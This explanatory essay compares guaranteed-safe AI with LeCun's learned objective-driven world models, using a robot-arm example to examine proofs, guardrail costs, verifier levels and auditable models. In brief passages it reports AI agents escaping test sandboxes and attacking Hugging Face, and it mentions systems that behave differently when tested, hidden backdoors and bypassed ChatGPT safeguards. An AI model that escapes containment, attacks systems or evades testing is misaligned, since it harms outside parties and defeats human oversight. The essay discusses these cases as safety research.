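# Guaranteed-safe AI and learned objective-driven world models: what safety guarantees each can support

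## Two designs that plan with a world model

A world model predicts how the state of the world changes after an action. A robot can use one to predict the result of a movement before making it, and an engineer can check whether that result is acceptable. Two proposals for safer AI rest on this idea. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which a verifier, a procedure separate from the AI system, shows that the system meets a written safety specification relative to an explicit world model. Objective-driven AI is the design of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Its planner searches for actions that minimise a cost, which it computes from the predictions of a neural network that has learned from data how the world behaves.

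A robot arm with two joints is enough to compare the two designs. The angle θ0 sets the direction of the first link at the shoulder and θ1 sets the bend at the elbow, both in radians. The arm, called Reacher, is simulated, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses it to test whether a network can recover the two angles from images. This example adds a person standing beyond θ0 = 1, so the arm must keep θ0 at or below 1. This limit is cruder than a real one would be because it restricts only the first link. With θ0 at 1 and the elbow bent towards the person, the hand would already be in the person's space.

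### The parts of guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and the name covers research agendas that several of them were already pursuing separately. The position paper argues for a line of research and illustrates it with sketched applications.

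The world model in this design predicts what would happen in the world if the AI system produced a given output. It needs only enough detail to express the safety specification, but it should cover every future effect that bears on that specification, erring on the side of caution where it can. For the arm, two angles, their speeds and a rule for how motor commands change them might be enough. If the motor sometimes overshoots by 0.02 radians, a cautious model treats every position within that margin as possible.

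The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the variables of the world model. For the arm, it could require that θ0 ≤ 1 at every moment of the task. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, for instance that the commanded motor current never exceeds a limit. The person at the bench cares where the link ends up, and working that out from the current requires a model of the arm.

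The verifier then calculates whether the system meets the specification relative to the model, or the probability that it does. It produces a certificate, such as a proof, that others can check without trusting whoever found it. Weaker forms of guarantee also count under the definition.

The AI system at the core of the design can be built in any way, and may be an opaque neural network. If the verifier can show that the system, or merely its output, satisfies the specification in the world model, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network. People need to understand the world model instead. They must be able to trust it, so it should ideally be interpretable, according to the paper.

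The application closest to the two-joint arm is a household robot that helps people who need support at home. Its proposed specification includes moving safely around people and ensuring that no harm comes to them, and its world model consists of the variety of home layouts and tasks, plus constraints on the robot. Both are stated in English, and most of the work is turning "no harm" into a formula over the model's variables. The arm example avoids that work only because it reduces harm to one angle.

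A simpler alternative is to test the robot. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) notes that developers of the most capable AI models rely on independent testing and on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods find real faults but can miss others. Evaluators examined ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. In the extreme case, somebody could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

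Tests can still support estimates of how often a system fails. A car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. The paper notes that they may not, since human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. It accepts that adversarial testing, randomised simulation and a better theory of how networks generalise would all tighten such estimates. But it objects that every empirical estimate assumes the test inputs resemble the inputs in use, which is hard to defend over long periods, and harder still if the system can tell a test from real use.

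This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but the alternative also depends on assumptions. A proof about the arm holds only if the model of the arm is right, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept this. They reply that any safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The advantage over testing is therefore that people can inspect the assumptions, and this advantage shrinks if nobody can read the model.

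### The parts of objective-driven AI

The other design comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), also a position paper, in which LeCun disclaims priority for nearly all of the separate ideas. He later presented the same architecture as "Objective-Driven AI" in slides for a talk at MIT (LeCun, 2023).

First, the perception module uses an encoder, a network that turns the camera image of the arm into a latent state, which is a list of numbers with no individually assigned meanings. The world model estimates what perception has missed and predicts the latent states that would follow from each sequence of actions the actor proposes. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts all the other modules to the task.

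The cost module drives the system's behaviour. It maps a latent state to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort", and it is a sum of two kinds of terms:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ are intrinsic costs, which designers hard-wire and training cannot change. For a robot, they might penalize excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. The TCⱼ belong to the critic, a trainable part that estimates from a state the intrinsic costs that will follow, so the system does not have to simulate far ahead every time. The critic learns by taking a past state from memory and adjusting its estimate towards the intrinsic cost that the system recorded some time later.

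A guardrail objective is a fixed term in this cost that is meant to give unsafe outcomes a high cost. For the arm, it is a term that rises when θ0 passes 1. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", but whether a fixed cost is an adequate safety condition is disputed. Two features of the formula matter to this dispute. First, the configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ and may change them from task to task, so a term's influence can change even if the term itself is fixed. Second, the term takes the latent state s as its input, and no entry in s is labeled θ0.

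### One planning cycle

Suppose the arm's two links have equal length and its hand must reach a cup. The arm starts with its first link at θ0 = 0.9 and its elbow at θ1 = −0.4, each joint can move by up to 0.4 per step, and the planner looks four steps ahead. Two poses put the hand on the cup: θ0 = 1.3 with θ1 = −0.8, and θ0 = 0.5 with θ1 = 0.8. The task cost is 1 for every predicted step at which the hand is not yet at the cup, and a guardrail term adds 10 for every predicted step with θ0 above 1.

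The cycle that LeCun calls "Mode-2" begins with perception: the encoder turns the current image into a latent state s₀, and the cost module computes and stores its cost. The actor then proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃. The world model simulates it one step at a time, sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ), feeding each prediction back in as the start of the next. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states. With the states translated back into angles, two of the candidate plans look like this:

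| Plan | Predicted (θ0, θ1) | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way | (1.3, −0.8) from step 1 on | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Long way | (0.77, 0), (0.63, 0.4), then (0.5, 0.8) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Next the actor looks for a lower-cost sequence and repeats the simulation until it settles on one. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can compute how a small change in an action would change the total cost, and adjust the action to lower it. This method fails when costs jump, as they do here, and for such cases LeCun allows tree search, dynamic programming and other techniques that don't need this calculation. In this example, the actor chooses the long way. Without the guardrail term, the totals would be 0 and 2, and the arm would swing its first link into the person's space because that is quicker.

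The actor sends only the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The system stores the states and their costs for the critic, takes a new image and plans again.

Control engineers have used this scheme for decades under the name model-predictive control. The main novelty, as Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, is that the predictive model is learned. They also distinguish the design from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. An objective-driven planner contains its own cost function, so it can evaluate an action without taking it, which is an advantage for a robot arm next to a person.

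The totals in the table are forecasts. LeCun first describes the cycle for a world where each action has one predictable outcome, then says that real situations differ because the world has randomness, the latent state leaves things out, and the learned model is imperfect. A plan that keeps the predicted θ0 at 0.98 may therefore put the real link at 1.03.

The architecture also has a mode without planning, "Mode-1", in which a policy network maps the latent state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. Planning is slow and occupies the system's only world model, so LeCun proposes training the policy network to imitate the planner's results and then letting it act alone. This matters for safety claims because the guardrail term does not directly affect how the arm moves in Mode-1. It affects the action only through the plans that the policy network learned to imitate,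 and the imitation is approximate.

### Why a JEPA predicts latent states

LeCun's preferred world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns to predict the latent state of one observation, rather than its pixels, from the latent state of another. For example, x might be an image before a movement and y an image after it. One encoder turns x into a latent state s_x, another turns y into s_y, and a predictor estimates s_y from s_x and an extra input z. Training reduces the distance between s_y and this estimate, D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)). The input z represents whatever about y can't be known from x. In LeCun's example, a car approaches a fork in the road, and z represents whether it goes left or right. In a planner, the predictor also takes the action as an input.

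The argument against predicting pixels is that most of them are both unpredictable and irrelevant to the task. Nobody can predict the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind or ripples on a pond frame by frame, at least not for long or with a reasonable amount of computation. A network that must still produce a single image learns to output the average of all the possible ones, which is why, according to Dawid and LeCun, such predictions are blurry. A JEPA's encoder can drop these details. For the arm, it could keep the pose and discard the flicker of the lamp above the bench.

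If both encoders output the same constant for every image, the prediction error is zero but the model is useless. To prevent this collapse, training also pushes s_x and s_y to carry as much information about their images as possible, and z to carry as little as possible. The resulting latent state is a compromise between being informative and being predictable.

That compromise doesn't refer to any angle, person or limit. LeCun writes that the architecture of the encoders and the predictor implicitly determines what gets represented, and he suggests adding extra outputs that learn to predict variables known to matter for the task. Training such an output to report θ0 would probably help, but its estimate would have errors, and someone has to know in advance which variables matter. The worrying case is a detail that is hard to predict and also matters for safety, such as a person's hand moving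 erratically near the arm. The pressure for information favours keeping that detail, the pressure for predictability favours dropping it, and the theory doesn't determine whether it is kept.

For longer tasks, LeCun stacks JEPAs in a hierarchy whose upper levels predict further ahead from coarser states. A level that plans "fetch the cup, then the plate" may not represent θ0. A limit on the angle would then have to apply at the lowest level, which keeps that detail.

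### Who is building it

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion in seed funding at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and that people should not expect a product within months. AMI plans to release open-source code. LeCun had given no date for a first world model when The News International covered the launch in *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

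Outsiders therefore have mostly research papers to examine. V-JEPA 2, a video model that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* offers as a technical example of the approach, dates from June 2025, before the company existed. A group of preprints from LeCun's circle followed in late May 2026. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), they gave the aim of JEPA training a mathematical basis and also showed that current models are brittle. The paper by Klindt and colleagues, from the same month, gives LeCun's affiliation as New York University. It proves a result about what a network represents and makes no claim about safe behaviour.

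LeCun's criticism on risk has been of the competing technology, large language models. He has long argued that they have flaws such as hallucination, which Financial Express notes could be dangerous in fields like healthcare. At the RAISE conference in July 2026, he again called them a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In its statement of purpose, AMI says it aims to build systems that are "controllable and safe", but it gives no specification or probability that anyone could check. Dalrymple and colleagues worry instead that sufficiently advanced AI might threaten human survival or permanently disempower people, which partly explains why they ask for so much more proof.

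### Who can read the model

Both designs explicitly predict what an action will do and judge that prediction against an explicit objective, for which an ordinary chatbot has no separate module. Both can search over actions before taking one, though LeCun's does so only in Mode-2. In Mode-1 it chooses an action without search or prediction. Guaranteed-safe AI allows any kind of core system, so an objective-driven planner could fill that role if somebody supplied a world model in which θ0 is a variable, along with a verifier for that model.

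The two designs differ mainly in who can read the state and the dynamics. In a guaranteed-safe design for the arm, θ0 is a symbol in the model, and the specification uses the same symbol. The rule "θ0 changes by at most 0.4 per step" is written out, so a robotics engineer can dispute it. In an objective-driven design, the state is a list of numbers and the dynamics are the weights of a network. One of the numbers may happen to track θ0, or each may mix both angles. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. They put a trained black-box simulator at 1 and causal models that human experts have fully audited at 3.

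A further difficulty is that a bound on the chance that θ0 exceeds 1 needs a model that assigns probabilities to outcomes. A JEPA assigns energies, which rank outcomes by how compatible they are with what came before. LeCun points out that energies can often be converted into probabilities but treats this as optional, and Dawid and LeCun suggest that, for practical reasons, we may have to give up on representing probability distributions for rich, high-dimensional predictions such as video. A low energy for "the arm stays clear" is therefore not a probability until someone has done the conversion and checked it.

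An engineer who doubts the readable model can point to the line that looks wrong. Until someone establishes what the learned model's numbers stand for, the engineer can only test that model by running the arm and comparing what happened with what the network predicted.

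## Stating the guarantee that is claimed

"The arm is safe" is too vague to check. A checkable claim specifies the outcome to avoid, the period it covers, the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the assumptions behind the probability. For the arm, one could claim that θ0 will certainly stay at or below 1 for the next 20 steps if the motor never misses its command by more than 0.004 radians per step. An engineer who doubts this can measure the motor's error, argue that the limit should be 0.9, or look for a mistake in the calculation.

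### The definition of a guaranteed-safe system

Dalrymple and colleagues require a claim of this kind from every system in their family. Under their Definition 3.1, a guaranteed-safe system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. The definition sets three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
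2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee (one that holds in the limit of unlimited computation) or something comparable.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximates them, as the cautious model of the overshooting motor did.

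The engineer can't meet the first criterion alone, because somebody has to decide how often the arm may enter the person's space, and that limit can't be derived mathematically. A regulator might set it using a societal risk curve, which specifies how many accidents of each severity are tolerable per year.

The paper's appendix puts the definition into symbols. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of subsets of X.

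- A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a distribution over the next action: π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A).
- A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of distributions over the next observation and state: m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).
- A safety specification ψ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1: ψ: Π × M → [0, 1], where Π contains all policies and M all world models.
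- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of values: V: Π × M → P([0, 1]).

A guaranteed-safe system is then a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) lies in some permissible set.

The model returns a set of distributions because the engineer may know that the motor's error never exceeds 0.004 without knowing how likely each smaller error is. In that case, the set includes every distribution within that range. A cautious specification for the arm defines ψ(π, m) as the lowest probability that θ0 never passes 1, taken over everything the model permits.

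The symbols alone guarantee little. They don't fix the permissible set, so only the risk criteria would prevent a developer from declaring that 0.9 is good enough. They also let the verifier merely estimate ψ, and an estimate can be too high. The appendix allows a verifier that runs indefinitely and refines its answer as it goes. Its condition for this case, V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′, appears to be reversed, since it would make later answers at least as wide as earlier ones, and the later set has to lie inside the earlier one for the answers to become more accurate.

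### A proof for the arm

Suppose the arm turns slowly towards the person. θ0 starts at 0.5, and at each of 20 steps the controller commands an increase of 0.02. Friction and the load in the hand cause a disturbance d of at most 0.004 per step in either direction. The world model is one line:

θ0(t+1) = θ0(t) + 0.02 + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ 0.004

In the worst case, every disturbance pushes towards the person and the angle grows by 0.024 per step, so θ0(t) ≤ 0.5 + 0.024t after t steps. This bound holds at t = 0, and because each step adds at most 0.024, it holds at every later step. It rises to 0.98 at t = 20, so θ0 stays below 1 through step 20. The verifier therefore returns 1 for ψ and certifies the plan. The certificate consists of the inequality and the argument for it, which anyone can check without knowing how the controller chose its commands.

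The model describes the arm only at the end of each step, but the specification applies at every moment. The proof therefore covers the time within each step only if the joint doesn't swing further out on its way from one position to the next, and the guarantee should state that assumption too.

If the disturbance can reach 0.01, the bound becomes 0.5 + 0.03t, which is 1.1 after 20 steps, and certification fails. The arm might still stay out of the person's space, because it would stop at 0.9 without disturbances and crosses the limit only if they add up to more than 0.1. But that is possible in the model, so the verifier can't rule it out. The engineer could certify just the first 16 steps, after which the bound is still 0.98, or slow the movement to 0.015 per step, which gives a bound of exactly 1. The original plan passes with any motor whose disturbance stays within 0.005.

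More knowledge about the disturbance can rescue a weaker guarantee. Suppose the engineer can justify that it averages zero at every step, whatever happened at the steps before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result about sums of such quantities, then limits the probability that the disturbances ever add up to 0.1 within the 20 steps:

exp(−2 × 0.1² / (20 × 0.02²)) = exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.082

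The 0.02 is the width of the range from −0.01 to 0.01. The verifier can now report that ψ is at least 0.918. This bound is sound and probably loose. It would fail for a worn gear that always pushes the same way, because the average would no longer be zero.

### How strong the verifier has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. The last column of the table applies each level to the arm.

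| Level | What the verifier does | Possible result for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | None |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | A few runs, none past θ0 = 1 |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, comparable across systems | The same 100 runs that other arms had to pass |
| 3 | Fills a test template with random values | Runs with random starting poses and loads |
| 4 | Generates new tests from the system's responses (black-box fuzzing) | Variations on the runs that came closest to 1 |
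| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) | Runs chosen to trigger unusual values inside the controller |
| 6 | Samples so that it would cover every input if it ran forever | Sampled disturbance sequences, with no date for finishing |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6 | The same, starting with disturbances that push towards the person |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much it has covered after a finite time | 99% of the possible sequences covered |
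| 9 | Establishes a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be 0 | At most 0.082 |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The proof that θ0 ≤ 0.98 |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. The tests at levels 1 to 5 can find faults, but they don't measure how many remain. At levels 6 and 7 the verifier would eventually cover every possible input, but that doesn't show whether it has covered nearly all of them or hardly any after a week of running. Level 8 adds a figure for how much has been covered. But if 1% of the disturbance sequences remain unexamined, the chance of failure is below 1% only if those sequences together occur less than 1% of the time.

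This standard is stricter than the wording of Definition 3.1, which accepts an asymptotic guarantee. A developer could therefore use a level 6 verifier and call the system guaranteed safe without having what the paper considers a strong guarantee. It makes sense to ask which verifier level a claim of guaranteed safety relies on.

The paper treats level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, even those far too long for anyone to read. Finding a proof is hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, and people only need to understand that program. An untrusted AI system can therefore do the searching, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. Proving even simple properties of software currently takes a great deal of specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to automate much of it with AI systems that interact only with a theorem prover and know little outside mathematics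 and computer science. But the checker cannot reject a false premise, so it will accept a correct derivation from "the disturbance never exceeds 0.004" even if the motor on the bench regularly misses by 0.01.

### When the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate of how much errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. Suppose the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The plan should then be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies as long as the model stays right, which it does for one step with probability at least 1 − ε, for two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on.

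Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 gives about 0.37 and an ε of 0.000001 gives about 0.999. If the arm's controller issues 100 commands a second, 1,000 steps take ten seconds. A model that is right 999 times in 1,000 would be impressive by most machine-learning standards, but here it supports almost no guarantee beyond the first few seconds. With the smaller ε, the figure still falls to about 0.70 after an hour and 0.06 after an eight-hour shift.

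These figures are lower limits on safety, and the real arm may do much better. For example, a disturbance of 0.005 makes the model wrong but does no harm while θ0 is at 0.6. The figures can also be too high, because multiplying the probabilities is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, errors at different steps might occur in different runs, and the safe lower limit is 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001.

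One way to keep n small is to deploy the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this because it makes guarantees more reliable and because shorter periods are easier to verify. Limiting the period helps less when the model is faulty, because repeating the proof doesn't correct a false premise, so someone would also have to check the motor between periods.

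The value of ε has to come from measurements or engineering judgement outside the proof. Without it, the claim "we have proved the arm safe" applies only to the model.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) used the same formula to criticise large language models. If each token (a word or part of a word) has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. The argument assumes that a language model's errors are independent and that it never recovers from one, which is a strong assumption. But if the formula is a valid objection to language models, it should also apply to a learned world model that feeds each prediction into the next. A planner can take a new image after acting and correct its course, but this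 doesn't help if the first action is the dangerous one.

### What "safe by design" delivers

In the same slides, LeCun calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", a phrase he repeated in a Paris talk that Language Log transcribed. He describes the guardrail objectives as terms that ensure safety, and applies them to the whole predicted trajectory and at every level of a planning hierarchy.

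For a planner that minimises cost, this description supports only a modest guarantee. Let Ĉ(a) be the predicted cost of an action sequence a. If the search succeeds, the chosen sequence a* has the lowest predicted cost of all the sequences the actor could have taken, so Ĉ(a*) ≤ Ĉ(a) for every other such sequence a.

Whether the search finds the lowest-cost plan depends on the method. Dynamic programming can find the true minimum of a small, discrete problem, but gradient descent through a neural network may stop at a plan that is only better than similar plans. Even the lowest cost may be high. If every available plan takes the arm past θ0 = 1, the planner carries out the one with the smallest total cost, unless somebody has added a rule for refusing. The inequality also doesn't connect Ĉ to what the real arm does. It contains no specification that a plan can pass or fail, and no probability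 that a regulator could compare with a threshold.

The design still has an advantage over language models, with which LeCun compares it. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), an interview transcript, he points out that a language model gets its objective from the prompt, which he calls a very weak specification because its effect depends entirely on training. An engineer writes a guardrail term explicitly, and the planner evaluates it for every plan it considers. This gives a verifier something to check, but the verification still has to be done.

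LeCun concedes part of this, saying in the interview that designing or training the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though a feasible one. He also says that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems also have to pass tests and get government authorisation. They do, but an airliner's safety record comes from particular certified aircraft that airlines have flown for decades. LeCun's architecture is still largely a research programme and has no comparable record. Dalrymple and colleagues also use aircraft as the standard, and they conclude that developers of critical AI systems should have to produce the same kind of evidence.

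More recently, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported LeCun's view of the incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain the agents. If he is right, the incidents show that a design can fail because nobody checked one of its premises well enough. The premise that the agent cannot reach the internet is as much a part of a safety claim as the limit on the motor's disturbance.

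### Penalties and hard constraints

Other costs can outweigh a guardrail that is implemented as a cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an intrinsic cost that includes violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints, so the planner adds the cost of a violation to all the others.

Suppose plan A has a task cost of 10 and no violation, while plan B has a task cost of 2 and a violation of 1. The planner minimises task cost plus w times violation, where w is the weight of the guardrail.

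| Plan | Task cost | Violation | Total with w = 5 | Total with w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 7 | 11 |

With a weight of 5, the planner selects B and enters the person's space to save 8 units of task cost. The plans tie at a weight of 8, and the planner selects A only when the weight is above 8.

Choosing a very large guardrail weight can work when the designer knows the largest possible saving in task cost and the smallest violation that matters. If task costs never differ by more than 10 and every violation counts as at least 1, any weight above 10 is enough. But if the guardrail measures violation in radians past the limit, the weight must be above 10,000 for a violation of 0.001 to outweigh the same saving. The configurator may also change the weights between tasks, so someone would have to show that they never fall too low.

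Uncertainty raises the required weight further. In LeCun's slides, the planner can consider either the average case or the worst case over the futures that are plausible under the model. If the model predicts a 1% chance that plan B leads to a violation of 1, an average-case planner adds only 0.01w to B's cost, and the weight must exceed 800 before the planner prefers A. A worst-case planner would add the full w, provided that the model includes that future among the plausible ones.

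Defenders of the design can reply that guardrails need not be penalties at all. LeCun himself says in the interview that the system can do nothing but accomplish its objective "subject to the guardrails", which is how one describes a hard constraint. With V̂(a) for the predicted violation, the planner would solve:

minimise task cost(a), subject to V̂(a) = 0

The constraint now rules out plan B however much time it saves, and no weight needs tuning. If no plan meets the constraint, the planner must report this and switch to a fallback, such as holding the arm still, which must itself be safe. A hard constraint also fits Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that it be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which is meant to relieve the pressure to optimise. A plan that keeps θ0 at 0.98 meets the limit of 1, and lowering the angle further does not satisfy the constraint any better.

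This is a good reply to the objection about trade-offs and brings the two designs closer together. Dalrymple and colleagues note that automated planners can verify their own plans, since they can generate plans that reach a goal and satisfy a formal safety specification. An objective-driven planner with hard constraints would be such a planner if people could trust its world model.

The constraint still applies to the predicted violation V̂, not the real violation. Suppose the learned model wrongly predicts that plan B keeps clear of the person. B has a task cost of 2 and a predicted violation of 0, so the planner selects it under the hard constraint, as it would under a penalty of any weight. A planner that searches many plans may well come across such errors, because a dangerous shortcut that looks safe also has a low task cost.

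A safety margin closes this gap if someone can justify its size. Let δ be the most by which the real θ0 can exceed its prediction anywhere along the plan. If the planner keeps the predicted angle at or below 1 − δ, the real angle stays at or below 1. The proof for the arm has this form. The model without disturbances predicts a final angle of 0.9, and the disturbances can add at most 20 × 0.004 = 0.08, so the prediction is below the limit of 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Here δ follows from a stated limit on the motor. For a learned world model, someone must work out how to read θ0 from the latent state and then find a δ for the predictions. Held-out data can supply a margin that covers the error at a stated rate, such as 95% of cases, but a hard constraint with that margin is only as reliable as that rate.

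## Building a world model that can be audited

The certificate for the arm depends on one line about the motor, which anyone with a sensor can test. People can audit a world model if they can do the same with all of it: find each assumption, understand it and compare it with the world. For the arm, what an auditor needs fits on a card:

- Named variables: θ0 is the angle of the first link at the shoulder, in radians from a line marked on the bench.
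- Stated dynamics: θ0(t+1) = θ0(t) + u(t) + d(t), where u is the commanded movement and d the disturbance.
- A domain of validity: commands of at most 0.02 per step, with at most half a kilogram in the hand.
- Explicit uncertainty: d lies between −0.004 and 0.004, and nobody claims to know how likely each value is.

Suppose somebody puts a one-kilogram weight in the hand and the disturbance rises to 0.006. The worst-case angle after 20 steps becomes 0.5 + 20 × 0.026 = 1.02, which is past the limit. The certificate no longer applies, but the model isn't wrong, because it never covered that load. An engineer can notice this because the card states the model's domain.

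Learned predictors often come without such a card. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post from the University of York, notes that these models often leave out operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies. Suppose a network without causal dependencies learns from recordings of an arm whose old controller always slowed it down near people. The network may learn that arms near people move slowly, and then predict a slow movement for a plan that commands a fast one. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, describes the same problem in industrial plants, where a model trained on a system under control also learns the controller's behavior. A causal model avoids this because it predicts what happens when somebody sets a variable to a new value.

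Ghosh proposes a test for models that control critical equipment. For every action the model proposes, it must output either a prediction of the consequence within a certified tolerance or a signal that it can't make one. A model of the arm that gives this signal for any load above half a kilogram could pass, while a model that never gives it would fail even if its average accuracy were better.

### The scale from 0 to 5

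Dalrymple and colleagues define the six levels of their scale for world models as follows:

- Level 0 has no explicit world model. Assumptions about the arm and the person are implicit in the training data and the code.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, such as a network that predicts the arm's next position.
- Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models with probabilities attached. People can't read the generator, but they can test whether it gives enough weight to particular models that scientists have proposed.
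- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited, possibly after machine learning helped to write them. The card for the arm is a tiny example.
- Level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Level 5 is the strongest but applies to few useful specifications. For example, it works for a limit on the motor current but not for the limit on θ0.

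Definition 3.1 sets no minimum level. A level 1 simulator could serve as m in the tuple, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that an opaque network covers every relevant effect, as the third criterion demands. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) pursues levels 2 to 4. It is the founding thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, which has since changed the programme's course. The thesis also requires teams of humans to audit the models, because every certificate would rely on the models as the ground truth about what can happen. The modelling language must therefore be one that people can understand and formal tools can process.

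By these descriptions, a JEPA belongs at level 1. The scale doesn't mention JEPAs, so this placement is an inference, and it may be slightly generous. A black-box simulator that outputs θ0 is easy to test on θ0, but a JEPA outputs a latent state, and someone must first establish whether its entries correspond to the angle. An objective-driven system acting in Mode-1 is effectively at level 0 because it doesn't consult its world model. A JEPA could contribute to a higher level if people extracted readable dynamics from it and audited those, but they would then be auditing the extracted model, not the JEPA itself.

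### Engineering models, including learned ones

For a real arm, engineers start from mechanics. The motor's torque, minus friction and the pull of the load, equals the link's inertia times its angular acceleration. They measure the inertia and the friction, and colleagues check the units, look for missing forces and repeat the measurements. Such a model usually fails because it omits something, such as a link that flexes or a gear that wears. Detailed models can also be too slow. Simulating a physical system from first principles can take hours or days per scenario, according to Ghosh, and a controller may have milliseconds to respond.

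Engineers dealt with the speed problem by using reduced-order models, which describe a system by a few numbers that capture its dominant patterns, predict how those numbers change, and convert the result back into physical quantities. Ghosh points out that a learned world model has the same structure, with an encoder, a latent state, dynamics and a decoder. But engineers could also calculate a bound on a prediction's error before using it, and learned world models still lack such bounds.

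One of Ghosh's examples is a system from the early 2010s that controlled cooling in a data centre. It estimated the temperature of the whole room from about a hundred measurement points and predicted how it would respond to new cooler settings. An analytical error bound determined when a prediction was reliable enough for the controller to use. Researchers tested the system in closed loop in a research facility. The method had serious limits, since it could represent only linear combinations of patterns, constants calibrated in one building did not carry over to the next, and the certified predictions reached only seconds ahead.

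That model learned its patterns, including the room's leaks and quirks, from measured temperatures. Guaranteed-safe AI permits this kind of learning, as long as people can inspect the resulting model and trust its stated uncertainty. Dalrymple's thesis rejects the idea that people should write down the world's complexity by hand, and expects AI "copilots" to build models under expert supervision. The data-centre model had a bound on its error, while a JEPA that learned from the same thermometers would have only a record of past accuracy.

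### Programs written by language models

Language models have made explicit world models much cheaper to write. In a code world model, a language model writes a program that computes the next state, and an ordinary computer then runs it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists the advantages: runs are exactly reproducible, formal tools can analyse the program, and the language model plays no part in the predictions once it has written the code. A program for the arm could look like this:

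```
def step(theta0, command, load):
    if load > 0.5 or abs(command) > 0.02:
        raise OutsideDomain
    return interval(theta0 + command - 0.004,
                    theta0 + command + 0.004)
```

These lines contain everything on the card, and the function makes no predictions outside its domain. A probabilistic program would draw the disturbance from a stated distribution instead of returning an interval.

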